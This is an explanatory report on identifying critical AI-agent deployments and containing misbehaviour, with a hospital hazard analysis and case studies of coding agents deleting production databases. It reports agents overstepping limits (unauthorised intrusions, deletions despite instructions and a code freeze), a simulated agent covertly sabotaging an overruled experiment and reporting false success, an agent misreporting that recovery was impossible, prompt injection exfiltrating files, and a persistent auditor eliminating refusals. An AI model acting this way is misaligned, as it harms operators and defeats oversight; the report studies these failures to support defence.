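# Preventing major harm from AI agents: identifying dangerous deployments and containing misbehaviour

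## What counts as agent misbehaviour, a critical deployment and containment

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses a series of actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human direction at each step. Companies use agents to write and run software, manage databases and complete office tasks that span several programs. The access that makes an agent useful for this work also lets it delete records, send money or enter computers it isn't authorized to use. Preventing major harm from agents involves identifying where a wrong action would do serious damage and limiting the damage when an agent goes wrong there.

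Much of the thinking comes from older fields. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) borrows from computer security the idea of treating an AI system as an insider who is not fully trusted. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) follows aviation and nuclear power in considering how bad a failure would be as well as how often it happens.

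### The agent loop

A chatbot answers a question with text, while an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats this loop until it finishes the task or needs human input. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent filing a user's expenses from a business trip. The agent transcribes photographs of the receipts, picks out each amount and vendor, assigns categories and submits the claim through the employer's software. If the software flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit, the agent may stop to ask the user whether to check the expense policy before trying again.

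*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, works. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

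The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into action. This matters for safety because something other than the model can block a requested action before the harness executes it.

Without such a refusal, an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone catches it. A reader may notice a wrong account number in a chatbot's answer before paying anyone, but if an agent types that number into a transfer form, the money may be gone before anyone reads the agent's closing message. In a small real case that Fortune reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July 2026, while working through an assignment to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip would have been harmless if the model had only written it in a chat window.

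The loop also gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of one. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real agents do better than this when the next result reveals a mistake and they can repair it, but that doesn't help with mistakes that take effect immediately and can't be repaired.

### Error, recklessness and goals of the agent's own

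Misbehaviour here means any action by an agent outside what its operators authorised or intended. It has three sources, which differ in what the agent recognised about the harm and what it was pursuing.

The simplest kind of misbehaviour is error, in which the agent lacks a fact, misreads one or fills in a wrong value. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid. It lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out.

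Recklessness is harmful action in narrow pursuit of the assigned task. The term comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. In one, Claude Opus 4.7's target was a fictional company, and it came across a real company with the same name. It recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but assumed, almost without checking, that the exercise covered it, and attacked. After OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test for this tendency using difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did.

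An agent may also act on a goal that nobody assigned, and the clearest evidence of this comes from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) made Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the research agent of a fictional AI laboratory. In the project's message history, messages under the agent's name objected to an experiment on a model's capacity for introspection, and the project lead overruled them. In the run described most fully, the agent replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, so that the intervention had no effect, and reported a routine success. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the eleven other models never did so in a combined 200 runs. The researchers had searched for a scenario that would produce such failures, and in 12 of the 20 Gemini runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test. The results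 therefore show that the behaviour can occur but are a poor guide to how often it occurs in real use.

Shah and colleagues classify both recklessness and unassigned goals as misalignment, since in both cases the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Separating the two is useful in practice because clearer limits on a task can help against recklessness but do less against an agent that has understood the limits and is secretly working around them. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

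Real incidents are harder to classify than these examples. Lynch and colleagues mention an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, after he rejected the agent's code. They count this as an agent pursuing its own motivation, but one could equally call it a reckless attempt to get the code accepted. Concealment doesn't show how to classify an incident either. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the evaluation group METR lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. Twenty-five involve both overreach and deception, and many of the 44 involve agents cheating on tasks that METR had set them. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence from its logs.

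Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person instructs the agent to do harm and the agent complies. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a startup founder asked GPT-5.5 to tidy a list of company assets by removing the line that recorded a $35,000 payment to himself, and it did.

Prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read, falls between misuse and misbehaviour. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts harms by the operator's intent and so classes injection as an unintentional failure, but injection could equally be called misuse by the outsider. The label hardly matters for limiting damage. As Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out, a password that never enters the agent's environment can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model.

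### What makes a deployment critical

A critical deployment is a use of an AI agent in which one wrong action, or a rapid series of them, could cause severe harm that is hard to undo. Whether a use qualifies depends on four properties.

Severity is the size of the harm if the action goes wrong, and it determines how much failure people should tolerate. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is far stricter than a program that sorts holiday photographs would need.

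Reversibility means whether, and how easily, anyone can restore the earlier state. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a harmful sentence, which a filter can still catch, with a deleted file or a completed payment, which it can't. Agent actions vary in how reversible they are, though the paper calls them irreversible without qualification. A programmer can often restore an edited file from its version history in seconds. Coding agents deleted companies' live databases in 2025 and 2026, and that kind of deletion may be permanent if no separate backup exists.

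An agent's speed matters relative to how quickly people can react. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of individually harmless queries an hour to another company's service, slowing it down for everyone else. At one million an hour, the agent would send nearly 17,000 queries in the minute an engineer might need to open the alert.

The last property is spread, which is how far the effects travel into connected systems, including other agents. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents passed work down a chain of other agents. In some cases, breaches of authorisation became more common as the chain grew longer, even though the agents completed more of their tasks.

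Severity and irreversibility make the harm major. An action that looks minor can cause such harm through speed and spread.

Two everyday actions show how much this changes the risk. Suppose an agent picks the wrong recipient once in every hundred tasks and handles a thousand tasks. If the task is drafting emails for a person to read and send, ten drafts carry the wrong name, and fixing them costs a few minutes. If the task is making bank transfers of $5,000, then $50,000 goes to the wrong accounts, and the bank may recover only part of it. The model and its error rate are identical. (If the agent starts sending the emails itself, much of the comfort in the first case goes too, since one of them may contain a medical record.)

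Rabanser and colleagues use the classical formula for this, in which risk is the probability of a violation times its expected severity:

risk = P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

Their scale gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1. The drafts therefore score 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 and the transfers 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, a fourfold difference, although the actual losses differ by a factor of thousands. A capped scale is reasonable for comparing models on a benchmark, but anyone deciding where to deploy an agent needs the real losses. The researchers also exclude safety from their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would otherwise look excellent.

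Better models don't necessarily lower the risk. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the possible damage, which its engineers call the blast radius, keeps growing as agents gain capabilities and access. If the likelihood of failure falls tenfold while the possible damage grows a hundredfold, the risk rises tenfold.

### Containment, in the order in which it acts

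Containment covers all the measures that limit what an agent can affect and that stop it once it misbehaves. An instruction such as "confirm before acting" is not containment, because it is only text in the prompt and can be lost. When a long task fills the amount of text that the model can process at once, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, and Li and colleagues warn that this routine step can silently drop the safety instruction. Rules therefore have to be enforced through permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive. Pan and colleagues advise operators to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, then restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted service account, the kind of login that one program uses to reach another.

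Limits on access are set before the agent does anything. They follow the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task needs. For example, an agent that answers questions about sales can work with read-only access to the database. Limiting access can't prevent an agent from misusing the access its task does need, so an agent that must pay invoices can still pay the wrong one.

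A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which the agent runs, meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. It can't block a route that its builders left open, by accident or on purpose. In the Claude incidents described above, the exercises were supposed to have no internet connection, but a misconfiguration gave them one. In a separate case, which an outside party reported to Anthropic, instructions hidden in a file led the company's Cowork agent to send a user's files to an attacker's account. The files left through Anthropic's own service, which the sandbox had to allow for the product to work. Anthropic has since closed that route.

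An approval gate holds a particular action until a person authorises it. A user might let an agent read a calendar freely but require a click before it invites anyone to a meeting. A gate doesn't ensure that the person pays attention to the request or understands it. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts.

Monitoring means that people or programs watch what the agent does, and sometimes its written reasoning, for signs of trouble, either live or in the logs afterwards. Monitors can still reach the wrong conclusion. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents, those that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the whole environment was simulated.

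A kill switch is a mechanism outside the agent that halts it or cuts off its access. A person can operate it, or a monitor can trigger it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspect, which monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A kill switch can't undo steps the agent has already taken, and stopping the agent can itself cause harm. Interrupting a database migration or leaving a pump without a controller may be more dangerous than letting the operation continue, so designers also need a safe state, a condition in which they can leave the system without causing further harm.

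Recovery covers any action that repairs the damage afterwards, such as restoring backups, reversing payments, cancelling stolen passwords and warning the people affected. It can't undo an injury or make a stranger forget leaked data.

None of the six is enough for a critical deployment, and the case for combining them assumes that their failures are unrelated, which needs checking. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten and their failures are unrelated, both miss the same action only once in a hundred. If they fail from the same cause, the figure may stay at one in ten. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so it is a mistake to multiply their separate failure rates, and a second copy of a model is a weak check on the first. Independent safeguards are protections that do not fail from the same cause and that no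 single agent can reach. The second condition matters most where an agent has broad access. If one set of credentials opens the live data, the backups and the controls of the kill switch, an agent that holds it can defeat every layer at once. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

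## Finding the dangerous deployments before anything goes wrong

Anyone who plans to deploy an agent has to judge the danger before there are any accidents to learn from. They can start quickly by looking at where the agent will work and what it can access. Tracing how each of its actions could lead to harm takes longer. Simulated tests can then show how the agent and its safeguards behave.

### Where the agent works and what it can reach

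For their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, began by reviewing 130 works on the risks of advanced AI. They found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Four of those 12 end in human extinction. The other eight are two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, and one each of war, cyberattack, economic disruption and manipulation of people.

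The researchers placed each scenario on a graph by severity, which is how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. Both scales run from 0 to 100 and use money as a stand-in:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. The mildest of the twelve scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71, and extinction scores 100. The researchers had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same damage estimate for both axes of the graph. A short disaster and a lingering one that caused the same damage would therefore appear at the same point.

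They derived three degrees from the graph. Deviation covers harm that is easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a limit they adapted from the US government's threshold for a national-level event. One of their examples is OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something without asking when the user had only told it to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost, and includes eight of the twelve scenarios. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and includes the other four scenarios, which all end in extinction. Since none of the twelve is a deviation, the researchers would not call deviations loss of control.

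These degrees suit a government preparing for national emergencies better than a company choosing where to use an agent. If an agent killed a hospital patient with an overdose, the harm would fall below the $1.4 billion threshold, as would the unwanted purchase.

The playbook's check of individual deployments is more useful for that choice. Stix and colleagues look at a model's surroundings rather than what it can do and is inclined to do, because experts don't agree on which capabilities lead to loss of control or at what level. They begin with the deployment context, which combines the environment the model is deployed in with what it is used for. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is in a military environment, but it poses much less danger than one that helps select targets.

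A context is high-stakes if a malfunction there would probably have severe effects, and if complexity and little time to respond make the malfunction likely to cause further failures. The researchers name critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development as high-stakes contexts. The first two recur in the scenarios they collected. They add AI research because of the concern that AI systems that speed up their own development could cause explosive growth in capabilities.

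The next step is to check the agent's affordances and permissions. An affordance is a resource or opportunity that lets the agent affect the world, such as an email account. A permission is authorisation to use an affordance in a particular way, so an agent with access to a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish them. For each affordance, the researchers advise considering whether the task needs it, listing every action it makes possible, and then using permissions to restrict it. Listing the actions can reveal dangers that aren't obvious from a tool's name. For example, an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials can give itself more computing power and wider privileges.

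Stix and colleagues recommend tighter limits for most high-stakes uses. They would rule out a few altogether, whatever the benefits and safeguards. Their example is direct control of nuclear weapons, where a loss of control would have "critical and absolute consequences". Safeguards can make such a failure less likely but can't eliminate the risk, and no recovery measure could repair the damage.

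EU cybersecurity law lists health among its highly critical sectors, so a hospital agent that orders medication already calls for care. Limiting its access also helps, since an agent that treats low potassium doesn't need to order opioids. But access limits can't remove all the danger, because the agent still has to order potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart.

### A hazard analysis of a hospital agent

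Engineers can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find out how an agent with only the access it needs could still hurt someone. The method comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is widely used in aviation, rail and defence. Many older methods examine how each component of a system could fail, but *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component is working properly. Engineers using STPA therefore look for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, whatever the reason behind them.

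Suppose a hospital wants an agent to read blood results and order potassium or magnesium for patients whose levels are low. Hospital analysts following Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) would begin with losses, the outcomes that the people involved won't accept. These include a patient's death or injury and a leak of medical records.

Next the analysts list hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard but the direction of the wind isn't, because engineers can control only the release. At the hospital, one hazard is that a patient is receiving a medicine or dose that doesn't suit their present condition, and another is that a patient is going without a medicine they need. Neither always ends in harm. Healthy kidneys can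 clear some excess potassium, for example, but the analysts have to assume a patient whose kidneys can't.

The analysts then draw a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A doctor instructs the agent, the agent places orders, and nurses and infusion pumps carry them out. Blood results and notes of earlier doses go into the patient's record, which is the agent's only source of information about the patient.

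Once the diagram is finished, they consider four ways each command could create a hazard. Each entry has to name the situation, because an order that saves one patient could kill another. They then state the opposite of each unsafe action as a constraint, a condition the system must meet.

| Unsafe action | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | The agent orders ten times the right dose of potassium | No dose may exceed the limit for that patient's weight, kidney function and latest result |
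| Missing order | The agent orders nothing when magnesium is dangerously low | Every dangerously low result must lead, within a set time, to an order or to a doctor's recorded decision against one |
| Order at the wrong time | The agent orders potassium from a result that is out of date | The blood result behind an order must be more recent than the patient's last dose |
| Order continued too long | A potassium drip keeps running after the level is back to normal | A continuing order must expire unless a new result supports it |

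A constraint can itself create a hazard. The expiry rule in the last row keeps a drip from running too long, but it may stop the drip too soon if a blood test is late. The analysts would need to add a requirement that a nurse gets a warning before any order expires.

The last step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen, because the cause can change the remedy. A tenfold dose may come from a misplaced decimal point or a mix-up of units, and a dose limit should stop it in either case. For the missing order, the remedy depends on the cause. The agent may have overlooked the result, or it may have made the right decision but sent a malformed request that the hospital's software couldn't process, a kind of failure that *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes. If the agent then reports that it placed the order, the doctor has no reason to look again. Better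 medical knowledge wouldn't prevent this second failure, so the hospital would have to compare the agent's reports with the orders actually in its system.

The badly timed order can happen without a fault anywhere. Say the laboratory correctly reports low potassium at six in the morning. A nurse gives a dose at seven under a doctor's standing instruction, and at eight the agent orders another based on the six o'clock result. The nurse and the agent both followed their rules, but the patient gets twice the intended amount.

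The drip may run too long because the agent's loop has already ended. If its task was to place the order, no agent is running when the next day's blood result arrives.

Hospitals can also hold an agent's orders as drafts until a doctor approves them. This mainly protects against wrong orders, and only if the doctor reads the drafts more carefully than users of coding agents seem to read permission prompts. It makes late and missing orders more likely, since a draft may wait while the doctor is busy. So the analysts have to examine the doctor's approval for the same four kinds of failure as the agent's order.

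### What simulated tests add

A hazard analysis lists possible failures, but it can't show whether the safeguards would catch them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested this for agents that work with simulated hospital records. Ghafouri copied correct runs, inserted one mistake into each copy to make 416 faulty runs, and had six language models judge whether each run was safe.

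Judges that saw only the agent's final answer couldn't tell correct runs from faulty ones, and flagged 56% of the correct ones. When the judges could see the agent's actions and the hospital data, a majority of the six caught 87% of the mistakes. A program that applied fixed rules caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. The program caught every skipped blood test but no wrong codes for drugs, tests or referrals, while the majority of judges caught all the wrong codes. Adding more judges helped much less than adding the program, because the judges made largely the same errors.

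If one run in a hundred were faulty in daily use, three out of four warnings from the best judge would be false alarms, and staff might soon stop reading the warnings.

The four unsafe actions in the table also show a gap in this test. Ghafouri's eight types of mistake include wrong orders, missing orders and orders placed without the necessary blood test, but none covers an order that runs too long. The simulated server doesn't save orders, so an agent never has to follow one up. Ghafouri also scripted most of the medication runs, because too few successful agent runs were available.

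Planted mistakes can't show how an agent would respond to someone who keeps pressuring it. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, July 2026) studied this with command-line agents, which work by typing commands to a computer. The user in these tests wants to commit a crime, so the study measures misuse, but it is still relevant to deployment because it shows how much harm an agent could do with the tools it has.

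Song and Qi built their tasks from 5,770 US court opinions. They picked out crimes that a computer could have helped with and turned them into instructions for an agent, which produced 836 usable tasks. They gave 300 of these directly to the agents. For 30 tasks they also used an auditor agent, an AI system trained to play a malicious user who plans ahead and doesn't accept a refusal. Another model simulated the email, databases and other applications, so no real system was at risk.

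The researchers tested eight models. When asked directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every task, GPT-5.2 refused 62% and Gemini 3 Flash refused 5%. Three large open models (GLM-4.5, MiMo-v2-Flash and Qwen3-235B) refused between 55% and 72%, and two smaller ones (Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B) refused between 16% and 39%. With the auditor agent, the refusal rate fell to zero for all eight.

Song and Qi also calculated a harm and risk score, which averages two ratings from 0 to 100, one for how much the agent helped and one for the scale of harm its work could enable. On the tasks they accepted when asked directly, the large open models scored 51–58 and the small ones 38–44. With the auditor agent, the eight models scored between 65.3 and 82.8. Claude Haiku 4.5, the strictest model when asked directly, had the second-highest score, 82.1. However, the auditor needed about 20 turns on average with it,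 compared with four or five for the open models.

These scores need caution because a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned all of them. It recorded two GPT-5.2 runs as refusals when the agent had done the harmful work and described it in the language of safety. The researchers found these errors by reading the runs, and GPT-5.2's refusal rate is zero only because they corrected them. A score of 80 is not a probability or an estimate of the number of victims. With only 30 tasks per model, a model with a true refusal rate of up to about 10% could still have shown zero refusals. The eight models are also weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

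Comparisons within the study are more reliable, and they support looking at the whole deployment. When Song and Qi gave Claude Haiku 4.5 realistic workplace files and internal applications, its rating for scale of harm rose from 65.7 to 83.7. GLM-4.5's rose from 60.7 to 71.0 when it ran inside a different agent program, OpenClaw. Results also depend on the tester. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 79% of the time when tested with Petri, an existing auditing tool, so a high refusal rate may only mean that the test was too weak.

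An operator can't determine whether a deployment is dangerous just by choosing a well-known benchmark. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found almost no agreement on which models were safer, with a concordance of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks covered different risks, but this also means that a good result on one is poor evidence about the risks the others cover. Their review of 40 benchmarks also found that designers test for outside attacks much more than for failures that begin with the agent itself.

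### Unknown likelihoods and unimagined failures

One objection is that the risk can't be calculated because nobody knows how likely the worst failures are. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered estimating probabilities for coding agents inside an AI company but decided against it. There is no established way to break loss of control into steps that can be assigned probabilities, no past catastrophe to count, and no mature test of what models are inclined to do.

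A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than one might expect. Suppose the hospital's agent places 10,000 orders without a fatal error, and each order carries the same independent risk. At 95% confidence, the true rate of fatal errors could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or roughly one death every three days at 1,000 orders a day.

STPA avoids the problem by assuming the worst conditions and ranking failures by the losses they lead to. Its drawback is that it produces very long lists. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), even a small system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios in which they lead to a loss. The list doesn't show which of these are likely. The hospital can use counts of its common errors and near misses to set priorities. For a rare error that could kill, it has to consider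 severity and whether anyone could undo the harm in time.

The other objection is that analysts only list failures they can imagine. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They claim only that the method leaves those choices open to inspection. Still, a fixed procedure does seem to help people notice what is missing. When Carlucci and colleagues applied a related method to published safety frameworks, other public documents and laws, they found a named role with the authority to widen a model's deployment but none with the authority to narrow it. The companies may have such a role internally, but outsiders can't check.

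Mylius (2025) notes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that AI developers mostly describe less structured ways of finding hazards than STPA, such as workshops and discussions with experts. Mylius argues that STPA can find causes these methods would miss, and cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and the pilot was about keeping a service running rather than about AI agents.

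Language models could extend the list and reduce the labour, but an analysis tool built on them can fail too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of such a tool, which found hazards including a report being emailed with unresolved errors and a tampered system description steering the whole analysis. A model may also overlook the same dangers as the agent it is analysing, especially if both come from the same developer.

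The problem of finding the sources of agent risk is still unsolved. A model might do worse than anything testers observe, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Developers often discover abilities and weaknesses only after release. Researchers know least about the risks when many agents interact, or when an agent relies on tools and components from outside suppliers.

This is a strong reason to combine hazard analysis with strict limits on access, since those limits also work against failures that nobody listed.

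## Coding agents that deleted production databases, 2025–2026

Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted the live databases of three small organisations during routine development work. All three got their data back. The people involved published accounts detailed enough to compare what they had told the agent with what it was technically able to do.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes losing the company's database while using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before making them in production, the live system. It found login details that didn't match and, though nobody had asked it to delete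 anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

To do that, it needed an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it also allowed programs to delete live data. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send commands to the service. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

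The backups were on the same volume, and the newest other copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

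Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS has all its data again. The deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps disaster backups at another site even for customers who never set up backups. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

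Crane's account dates the deletion to Friday 24 April, while a blog post, *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), gives the 25th. Crane had been waiting 30 hours for an answer from Railway, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup. The missing three months of data came back about three days after the deletion. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the 30 hours as an outage and also reports significant data loss.

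The token made this a critical deployment, but anyone listing the agent's tasks would probably not have called it one, because the tasks were on a test system. The affordance check described earlier would have revealed the risk only if it had covered every file the agent could read.

### Replit and DataTalks.Club

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and according to SaaStr he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Replit offered no way to lock the system, so the freeze existed only in his messages to the agent. Lemkin also hadn't realised that his app used one database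 for both testing and live data.

DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering, lost its course platform on 26 February 2026. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, founder Alexey Grigorev says he was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud. The agent advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

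Grigorev managed his systems with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and lists everything it controls in a state file. That file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped the process, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied over the old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare the duplicates with the originals.

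Grigorev didn't notice the agent replacing the current state file with the old one. The agent then proposed Terraform's destroy command as a "cleaner and simpler" way to remove the duplicates. This sounded logical to him, so he let it run. But the state file now listed the real course platform, and Terraform deleted all of it, including the automatic backups and two and a half years of student work. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table held 1,943,200 rows, although the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) treats the data as lost.

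| Case | Instruction that failed | Missing technical barrier |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Run no destructive commands unless the user asks | A token limited to domain settings, and a delay before deletion |
| Replit | Change nothing during the freeze | A separate live database that the agent couldn't change |
| DataTalks.Club | Delete only the duplicates | Deletion protection on the live database, and backups outside Terraform's control |

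### Why the instructions didn't hold

Each of these instructions was only text in the prompt, which can make a forbidden command less likely but can't stop one the model has already produced. The service that receives the command gets only the request and the token, so Railway's server had no copy of Crane's rules. Abdelwahab describes Railway's API as running an action once a program identifies itself and requests it.

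A written rule also has to cover the action it is meant to prevent. The rule that Crane's agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a volume does far more damage than the examples in that rule, but it isn't a git command. The agent didn't extend the rule to cover it, as a sensible reader would.

The agent at DataTalks.Club may have been trying to obey. It had the right instruction but was wrong about what the instruction applied to, so a more obedient agent could have done the same thing. An access restriction doesn't depend on the agent's understanding. If the agent's token can't delete the production database, the request fails even when the agent thinks it is cleaning up a test system.

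### What the confessions are worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents the reply as a written confession. The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though it is reasonable evidence of which rules were in the prompt.

When a model is asked why it deleted a database, the question already implies that it did something wrong. The model can draw on the commands and any reasoning still in the conversation, but it has no record of the computation that led to the deletion. Its explanation is plausible, but it might have written much the same apology if the cause had been different. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, a short item in The Verge, advised readers to treat the details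 with caution because some of them came from the chatbot.

These statements can be wrong. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had panicked, that it had destroyed every version of the database, and that a rollback wouldn't work. But Replit's documentation, which The Stack (2025) quoted, described a rollback that covered database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data. He told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's account. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

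Logs are better evidence of what an agent did. To learn why it did so, investigators can repeat the task with one condition changed, as Anthropic did when it added clues that nobody had authorised an attack. For PocketOS, they could clearly label the volume as production and see whether the agent still deletes it.

An agent's quick admission is still useful because it alerts people to the damage. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal website, then promptly said that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer could start recovery without first having to discover the loss.

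### The nine seconds with each safeguard in place

If the token had been able to change only domain settings, Railway's server would have refused the deletion request and PocketOS would have stayed online. Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or one environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that customers couldn't easily tell which to choose. Crane reasonably wanted limits on what a token can be used to do as well, since a token limited to the production environment could still have deleted the production database.

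An expiry date on the token would have helped only if it had already passed, since even a one-hour token lasts far longer than the nine seconds the deletion took. Expiry does prevent a build-up of old tokens that still work in forgotten files, which is where this agent found one. Railway now directs agents to a connection that uses short-lived tokens and stores none on the user's disk.

PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but the same token gave access to both. If the environments had been in different accounts, and the agent's computer had held only the staging token, the request couldn't have affected the live volume. At worst, the agent would have deleted some test data.

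Within days of Lemkin's loss, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. In February 2026 Replit let the agent read live data but not change it. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because publishing an app also applies structural changes the agent made in the test version, such as deleting a column. According to its current documentation, Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them. SaaStr's complaint that users can't enforce a true freeze was still unresolved after Masad's announcement.

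If Crane had kept a nightly backup that the token couldn't access, he would have lost at most a day of bookings once he had restored it. The database would have disappeared in nine seconds anyway, causing an outage. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends storing regular copies elsewhere. Another provider is a good place for them, as long as its password isn't on the computer the agent uses.

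PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both recovered their data from copies that only their hosting companies could restore. Grigorev no longer relies on such copies and keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works.

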